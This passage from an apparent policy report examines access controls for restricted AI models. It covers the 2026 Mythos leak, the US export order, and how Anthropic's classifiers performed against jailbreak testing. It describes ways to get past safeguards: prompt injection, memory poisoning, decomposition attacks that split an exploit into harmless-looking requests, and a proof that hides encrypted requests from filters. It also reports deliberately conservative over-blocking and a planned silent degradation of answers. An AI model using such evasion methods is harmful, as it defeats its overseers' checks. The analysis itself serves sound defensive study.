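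An approving body first vets the researcher as usual. Her device then picks a secret number, *s*, and encodes it so that the body can sign it without seeing it. When she wants access, her device sends the AI provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a number and the body's valid signature on it but reveals nothing else. The provider can check the proof against the body's public key. It learns that an approved researcher is asking, but not which one, and it cannot tell whether two proofs came from the same person. The same method can prove a single fact from a credential, such as the holder's nationality or possession of a biosafety certificate.

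This privacy makes misuse harder to investigate. A provider that cannot link requests cannot tell whether the parts of a decomposition attack came from one researcher or several. It also cannot ban the person responsible, because it does not know which credential to cancel.

Designers can give up some anonymity to solve this. For example, the device can compute a pseudonym from *s* and the current month, and prove that it did so correctly. The provider can then link a member's requests within a month and block her until the month ends, but cannot link her requests across months. Longer periods allow better audits but give less privacy. Permanent revocation needs more, such as a list of cancelled credentials and a proof from each user that hers is not on it. Someone must also work out which credential to list. An outside body could hold a key that reveals the member behind a pseudonym, but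 her anonymity would then depend on that body's restraint. Several bodies could each hold part of the key so that none could unmask her alone, but they would still need a rule for when to do it and people to apply it.

Researchers have tried for some time to combine privacy with accountability in these credentials. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on privately inferred credentials, cites both zk-creds, which derives anonymous credentials from existing identity systems, and CanDID, whose stated aims include holding users accountable and stopping one person from posing as many. For trusted access to AI, the problem is more political than mathematical. Providers say they need to monitor approved users because vetting can fail, and OpenAI and Anthropic both built their programmes around identified customers.

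### What a signature proves, and how much it adds

NIST says that successful authentication proves "possession and control of the authenticator", but this does not establish the user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues, who propose hardware controls, acknowledge that a chip running a search for software vulnerabilities also cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

In November, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tried to measure what cryptographic checks add to ordinary access rules. They studied AI agents, which can use tools such as email and databases, and not the release of models. In their design the agent only proposes an action, and a gateway outside it decides whether the action goes ahead. The gateway allows a request only if all four parts of this rule hold:

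credential valid AND policy satisfied AND attestation valid AND risk score ≤ 75

The policy has four fixed rules. The tool must be on the list for the user's role, restricted data requires an administrator, the data must belong to the user's own organisation, and a request made on someone else's behalf needs a trust score of at least 0.65. The overall risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the user's behaviour, the sensitivity of the data, the level of trust and signs of danger in the prompt.

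Ali and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks from eight families. Of the rest, 555 were requests that the gateway should allow, and the others were harmless in intent but broke a rule. They ran all of them through six configurations, adding or removing checks to see what each contributed. They then repeated the experiment on ten sets of requests, with these average results:

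| Checks in force | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based control | 70.5% | 0% |
| Role-based control, plus a check that data belongs to the user's organisation | 74.3% | 0% |
| Full policy rules and risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Full policy, plus credential checks, attestation checks or both | 77.5% | 4.3% |

Policy rules raised the share of attacks prevented by 6.2 percentage points over role-based control, and cryptographic identity checks raised it by a further 0.8. But most of the policy gain came from checking whose data the user was requesting, which a well-configured conventional system would already do. Compared with such a system, the full policy added only 2.3 points. All the false denials came from the policy rather than the cryptography. In the main set of requests, most of them were legitimate requests made on someone's behalf that fell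 below the trust threshold.

The gain was only 0.8 points because few attacks in the main set could be stopped only by the signature check. Of the 1,093 attacks, 101 involved compromised credentials, and policy rules had already stopped 93 of those for other reasons. The signature check caught the remaining eight, which looked legitimate except that six carried a signature from the attacker's own key and two carried a credential taken from another request. The gain would have been larger with more forged credentials in the set, and Ali and colleagues say that the small increment does not measure the overall value of cryptography.

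The main set paired every bad credential with tampered software, so credential checks and attestation caught the same eight attacks. When the researchers made the two faults independent, 92 attacks across the ten sets got past the policy. Credential checks alone stopped 61 of them, attestation alone stopped 58, and the two together stopped all 92. This is decent evidence for using both, at least against forgeries. A request signed with a stolen key would still have passed, and so would an exact copy of an earlier valid request, because the prototype kept no record of used credentials. Passkeys prevent such copies from working at sign-in because each sign-in requires a response to a fresh challenge.

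Identity checks did not stop attacks that came through a legitimate account. Prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains hidden instructions, succeeded in 46.6% of cases in the main set even with every layer switched on. Planting false information in the agent's memory succeeded in 57.9%. The requests in these attacks used permitted tools on permitted data, so the gateway had little basis for blocking them. An approved user with bad intent poses much the same problem for a trusted access programme.

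Ali and colleagues also tried a version of the gateway on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark of attacks on agents. This version checked whether the user had named an action's destination or the organisation already knew it, and whether the user had asked for high-risk actions such as deletions. It blocked 523 of the 588 attacks it could be judged on, and allowed every necessary step in 91 of 97 legitimate tasks. The attacks it missed included a phishing link sent to a real colleague, which was harmful because of its content rather than its destination.

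None of this involved a live model. The researchers wrote both the artificial attacks and the rules meant to stop them, and in AgentDojo they replayed prepared tool calls, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed. The experiment also assumed that the attacker did not control the key-management service or the authority that decides on requests, which excluded the threat that matters most to supporters of technical enforcement. An administrator who could edit the gateway's four rules could have let any of the blocked attacks through.

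## When an access rule has no working check behind it: two cases from 2026

Every request passed through the gateway that Ali and colleagues tested, but two access rules in 2026 had no working check behind them. In April it emerged that a few outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organisations. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the rule did not bar.

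### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, said a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named. The group also gave its reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Members told Bloomberg they gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly had no access (Tech Brew, *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA*, 2026).

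The group met in a Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models. Its members reportedly guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group used material hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI, and that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. That person's access reportedly made the guess useful.

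Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or any spread beyond that environment. The statement did not confirm the date, the guessed address or the contractor's role.

It is fairly safe to say that the group had access in April, because Bloomberg's reporters watched the model working. The claim about launch day rests on the unnamed source and the group's own account, and the reassuring details rest on the same sources. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats that the group did not use Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, and other reports describe its members as curious. All these articles appeared within three days, before Anthropic had reported the findings of its investigation.

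If the launch-day claim is right, the group used the model for two weeks before the story broke. Anthropic's reference to "a report claiming unauthorized access" suggests that the company may have learned of the problem from outside.

### Which controls would have stopped the group

With complete mediation, the server would refuse any request from an account without access to the model, so an outsider would gain nothing from knowing the model's address. Something in the vendor's environment let the requests through. The right remedy depends on what access Anthropic had meant the vendor to have, which is not clear from any of the reports.

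If the vendor used other Anthropic models but had no reason to use Mythos, a list on Anthropic's servers of the customers allowed to call Mythos would have blocked every request from the vendor's environment, however well the group guessed. Such a list is a basic software setting. If it was missing, the failure was embarrassing but easy to fix.

Suppose instead that some of the vendor's staff were supposed to have Mythos and the outsiders came in through a shared account or key. A list of approved customers would not have stopped them. Anthropic would have needed to approve named people, not just their employer (per-user entitlements), and to bind sign-in keys to devices so that an approved person could not give a password to friends on a forum. An allowlist of internet addresses, which OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, would probably not have helped, because the requests came through the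 vendor's environment, whose address would have been on the list.

The contractor may have had personal approval. That would be the hardest case to prevent, because no sign-in check stops someone who is allowed to sign in. He could have typed the group's questions himself and pasted back the answers. A device-bound key would still have slowed the group to the pace of one person and tied every request to his name, which might have deterred him.

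Alerts on new users are more useful here than they would be on a public model, because only about 50 organisations had access on launch day and a person could plausibly have looked into each unfamiliar account. But these alerts don't trigger if outsiders borrow an existing account, and when they do trigger, someone has to act on them.

Encrypting the weights or tying them to approved hardware would have made no difference, because nobody reported that the group took the weights. Unauthorized people were using the model where it was supposed to run. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic or the vendor could at least end the group's use by cancelling a credential.

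David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". If, for illustration, each of 2,000 people has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Anthropic later set a limit of 25 users per organisation for its top tier, which would cap 50 organisations at 1,250 people and lower the figure to about 71%. Limiting the number of users therefore makes a leak somewhat less likely, but does not remove the need for a way to detect one. Lindner also said that China must already have breached Mythos, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of unauthorised access in this case.

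### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts of the next day conflict. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks.

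The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located, including its own foreign employees. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic already banned use from within China and said the White House had not raised the matter with it.

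The order took effect immediately, but the models remained available for hours. Willison (2026), the developer who had thought the Glasswing restriction necessary, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model was still replying at 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and became unavailable a minute later, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. That is quick for withdrawing a product from so many users, but during those hours the ban on foreign nationals had no technical enforcement, because only systems belonging to Anthropic and the companies that resold its models could refuse a request.

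Americans could lawfully have kept their access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for cutting them off: the order applied at once, and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The penalties also favoured a total shutdown, since serving one foreign national by mistake could have been an offence, while cutting off millions of Americans did not violate the order. Political scientist Andrew Reddie says the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But before the order existed, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had warned that export rules depend on the recipient's nationality and location, and that AI providers have no reliable record of either because users can falsify both.

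Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the terms quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks without public access. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

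### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company without public rule-making. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds an odd fit between the rule Lutnick cited and his order. The rule concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lutnick also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

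For foreign nationals living in the United States, the order relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. It is unclear whether answering a prompt releases any technology, since the user sees the reply but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

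The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a large number of another model's answers. If enough answers let a rival copy much of what a model can do, access begins to look like a transfer. The essay's counterexample is compiled software, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though people can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

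Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He separates three things that it might be trying to control, and each would need a different check:

| What the rule covers | Whose nationality the provider must know | Where the check would sit |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Employees who can handle the files | The provider's internal systems |
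| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Anyone whose request would produce one | After a classifier has identified the answer |
| Any use of the model | Every user | Every sign-in and program request, including those through resellers |

Controls on access to the weights have the clearest legal basis and are the easiest to enforce. Laboratories and defence companies already use technology control plans for staff, which combine screening, logging, training and audits. But a rule on the weights would not have affected ordinary users of a hosted model, and Rozenshtein thinks it might have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order covered any use of the model, which has the weakest legal basis for control and is the hardest to check. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes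 this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asks whether Commerce had followed the consultation process required by statute, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued five days later. It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court did not rule on whether hosted access is an export.

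### Vendors and resellers as enforcement points

Anthropic sold its models through other companies as well as its own website. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through its Bedrock service and a version of Anthropic's own platform, and offered Mythos 5 to existing Mythos Preview customers (AWS, 2026). Google and Microsoft also sold access through their clouds, and programmers could choose Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

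On the night of 12 June these companies had to act too. According to a status notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), Anthropic "asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The notice is timed at 9:26 p.m. Eastern, about half an hour before Willison lost his direct connection. GitHub (2026) suspended the model across all versions of Copilot the same day. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have cut off Amazon's customers without Amazon. By then Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller, and the source of the report that had prompted the order.

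The resellers carried out this instruction well because switching a model off for everybody requires no knowledge of who is using it. To switch it off only for foreigners, Amazon would have had to know the nationality of each person using the model through a customer's account, and most of those people have no direct dealings with Amazon.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, shows how many steps can separate a model's provider from its users. A company's sales software or coding tool may send requests to Fable 5 in the background on behalf of employees in several countries. If the tool switches automatically to the newest model, the company may not know that it uses Fable 5. The firm advised clients to look for alternative model names, routing rules and fallback settings, and to find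 out whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model. Requests from all of a company's employees may reach the provider under a single key.

Just Security argues that a company that both develops a model and serves it to users is the exporter, and that civil liability applies even if a user tricked the model. When a reseller and a software supplier stand between the developer and the user, it is less clear who has to check the user. Employers might end up doing it. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that global law firms might have to decide which lawyers may use which tools based on citizenship instead of role.

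The vendor in the April case had a harder job than Amazon had in June. Amazon turned off one model, while the vendor had to continually control who could use Anthropic's systems. According to The Next Web, the weakness was in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls on its credentials. A provider can narrow that gap by having its own servers check each person, but then it has to know who works for the vendor and when someone leaves.

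Restoring access also depended on several companies. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for its own products, but for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds it promised only to move as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Amazon's cloud on 1 July.

### Failed administration or missing controls

Someone who distrusts administrative policy can cite both cases. Anthropic vetted the Glasswing organisations, but outsiders reportedly gained access on the first day. The Commerce Department wrote a rule that Anthropic could not apply as written, and people the rule allowed to use Fable 5 lost access to it for weeks.

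The evidence better fits a more ordinary explanation, at least for April. Lists of who may call which model, individual sign-ins and alerts for unfamiliar accounts are standard features of business software. The staff who run these controls can change them, so they are technical enforcement only in the weak sense. Anthropic has since adopted some of them in its October programme. Limits that the operator cannot waive alone protect against the operator loosening its own rules, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic did that to let the group in. If the contractor did have personal approval, better vetting and monitoring might have caught him, but a stronger technical barrier would not have.

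In June, Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign persons under the order, and stronger access controls would not have supplied that information. The company could have collected it with enough notice, but the work would have been considerable because the order's definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents. A passport check alone would have turned away a French citizen with a US green card, who was entitled to use the model. Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence, staff or trustworthy software to check it, a record on each account, and a sign-in method that let only the verified person use the account.

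Checking users' immigration status would also have been expensive for a public model. Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of users, and at Wybitul's figure of just under $2 per identity check, checking 100 million of them would cost nearly $200 million. An ordinary identity check may not even establish immigration status. Mythos 5, however, went to a small group of organisations that already held personnel records. With a few weeks' notice, each organisation might have been able to attest to the status of its own staff. Anthropic would then have relied on those organisations much as it relied on its vendor in April.

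Cryptography could make the result of a citizenship check reusable. With an anonymous credential, Amazon and GitHub could each verify a user's citizenship themselves. But the issuer would still have to inspect the user's documents first, and if it accepted a convincing forgery, the resulting credential would pass every later check.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem for the organisations on Lutnick's list by making access depend on the employer, regardless of whether an employee was foreign. Anthropic presumably already had the employer's identity in its customer records.

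## How well classifiers separate permitted from forbidden requests

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic still knew little about most of the people using it. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted model, Mythos 5, and classifiers that judge each request are the main safeguard keeping ordinary users from its hacking capabilities. These classifiers can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. Anthropic can make one error less common by changing the threshold for blocking, but this makes the other more common. It needs a better classifier to reduce both.

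### What happens to a flagged request

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, on altered versions that imitate likely jailbreaks, and on attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because it thought these would enable widespread abuse.

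Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and notify the user. By default, a program that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal and a reason, though its developer can choose the fallback instead. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, since someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer. An attacker who beats the classifiers gains the stronger model's extra capability, which is large for writing exploits. In a test on known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

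The classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier language models. Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5 less effective at that last kind of work without telling the user. Willison (2026) believed the company had never announced such silent interventions before. Anthropic replaced them with a visible fallback within two days of the launch.

### Where Anthropic drew the line

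At first, the line between permitted and forbidden biology requests was crude, and most requests on the subject went to Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity requests are divided more finely, into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of water and power systems, help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic planned to block high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and exploit development, on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, tend to help defenders. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. A block on a benign use, such as debugging, patching or analysing logs, is probably a false alarm.

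One of these distinctions is especially hard for a classifier to make. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models could find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The difference depends on code the model has not yet analysed and on what competing models can do that month, and the request contains neither piece of information.

### Attempts to get past the classifiers

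Anthropic tested the classifiers without trying to evade them. On a benchmark in which a model tries to write exploits for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They did so after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had presumably done some of the work by then.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. The worst outcome would be a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each task. At launch, Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty, which pays people who find jailbreaks, had run for over 1,000 hours without turning up a universal one. Most of that effort went into a public contest that used Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards, rather than Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on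 only one of the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak. Participants in these contests could not automate attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, though a paying API customer could presumably do both.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further in less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task with tools, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI was still working on the attack when Fable 5 launched. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5's safeguards with others, because the testing window was short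 and the testers had to adapt their methods.

Another outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a classifier can stop every published jailbreak and still fail against a new one designed by a skilled team.

Anthropic's automated attacker could backtrack after a block and had up to 400 turns per task. It succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of these tasks were simple. On a harder task, the security firm Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The firm had developed its method against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it.

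Together, the tests are good evidence that Fable 5's classifiers make jailbreaks slower and more expensive, which was Anthropic's stated aim. The company expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but thought that stopping every jailbreak was probably impossible. AISI has seen a similar trend across the systems it tested. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found some kind of bypass in every one, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. Such a delay is useful mainly if the provider notices the attack while it is happening.

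### The Amazon report

In the bypass that led to the June shutdown, Amazon's researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This was much more limited than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then tried the same problems on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

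If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin. That description fits the flaw-finding better than the exploit code, since the company's list puts exploit development in the high-risk category. Anthropic also had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but it says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

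The classifier that Anthropic trained in response blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic knew the technique when it trained the classifier, so this figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block an unfamiliar one. The new classifier also flags more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though, by Anthropic's own account, the technique had given attackers no new ability.

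### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the industry and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it drafted a scale that scores each one on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
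- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

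Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By that logic the Amazon finding would probably rate at or near CJS-0, yet it helped bring about export controls. The scale would at least have shown where the two sides disagreed. But a developer assessing a flaw in its own product has a reason to score it low.

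### Tests of Fable 5.1

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than saying that no universal jailbreak was found. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not count as critical.

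Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one of these to be permitted patching work. In the other ten, the testers had used the decomposition attack that Wybitul described, splitting the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and didn't reveal the target or the overall goal. Four of the ten sessions ended in a working exploit, each with help from a less capable model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless-looking pieces, and in the fourth it wrote the part that aimed the attack.

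Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. This is a prediction, not a test result. The attack is also hard to detect with any classifier that judges one conversation at a time, because no single request broke the rules.

Other testers had less success. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan sent 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

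### What the mathematics rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that filtering has limits that better training cannot remove. For some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that a filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but which take others a long, predictable time to solve.

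The puzzle in the proof uses repeated squaring. For example, starting from 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With enormous primes and a huge number of squarings, cryptographers believe that nobody can find the answer quickly without knowing the primes, even with many computers working in parallel.

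The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker picks the primes, works out the puzzle's answer by the shortcut, and uses it as a key to encrypt a forbidden request.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. The attacker feeds them to a text generator in place of the random numbers it normally uses to choose words, and gets an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

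A filter that has less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot detect that the prompt contains anything hidden. Ball and colleagues also proved that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no filter with a realistic running time can detect the harmful prompts, even if it is slower than the model. Checking outputs instead of prompts can fail too. They constructed a case in which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones, even with more computing time than the model.

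These results establish that models exist for which filtering fails, not that every practical filter fails. The model in the main proof contains a special routine for decoding hidden requests, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. The proof does not show that Fable 5 would decode such a prompt. The theorems also concern filters without access to the model's internals, while Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal activity and might detect a dangerous request after the model has decoded it. The result about outputs requires harm that the filter cannot recognise, whereas working ransomware is often recognisable.

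The imbalance in the proof does exist in practice, though. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the model they guard, so the model may understand a coded or indirect request that a classifier cannot. The proof is a good reason to distrust any promise that an outside filter will catch everything, but it gives no estimate of how many real attacks will succeed.

### False alarms

At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper bound on total disruption but does not measure the false alarm rate. Like Wybitul's estimate, it is also an average, so it does not show how unevenly the burden falls. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate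 work would go to the weaker model.

Anthropic has since narrowed the blocking. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks. The company had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts on the changes and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how much it missed.

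Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% improvement in cybersecurity, but describes it both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions per session in the company's coding tool, which are different measures. Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 often could not do. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, where attackers without the source code usually have to search. This rule is much easier to apply than the earlier one about what other models can find, because a classifier can detect whether a user has supplied source code.

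### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

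99 / (99 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

or about one in 506. Catching the last harmful request would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% would raise the share to about 0.5%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%. A flag this weak can justify sending a request to another model, but it would be a poor reason to ban someone.

Verifying identity helps because it separates groups whose flagged requests have different odds of being harmful. Suppose vetted security professionals send 40,000 of the harmless flagged requests, and five of the harmful ones come from their accounts because the accounts were stolen or vetting failed.

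| Users | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5 | 40,000 | 0.01% |
| Unverified | 94 | 9,995 | 0.9% |
| All | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

If the provider stops blocking verified users, it removes 80% of the false alarms, but six harmful requests get through instead of one. About one in 107 flags on unverified users is correct, a higher rate than before.

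The exemption for verified users depends on attackers not getting verified. Suppose attackers learn that verification is the easiest way past the classifier, and 50 of the 99 harmful flagged requests now come from verified accounts. Only about one in 800 flags on verified users would be correct, so each exemption would still look reasonable, but about half of all the harmful requests would get through.

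## What human reviewers can know and who can overrule them

A provider that stops blocking verified users depends on the people who verify them. Reviewers at AI companies admit applicants, judge use that a classifier has flagged, and grant exceptions to the usual rules. What they can know varies greatly between these jobs, and someone else can often overrule them.

Jarmak, who found scripts bypassing one of her own approval queues, distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. In an advisory review, a person can record a rejection, but the system can still proceed. An effective gate connects the decision to an enforcement point, so a rejection changes what the system can do next. The reviewer also has to see the relevant evidence in time to act on it. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid that evidence.

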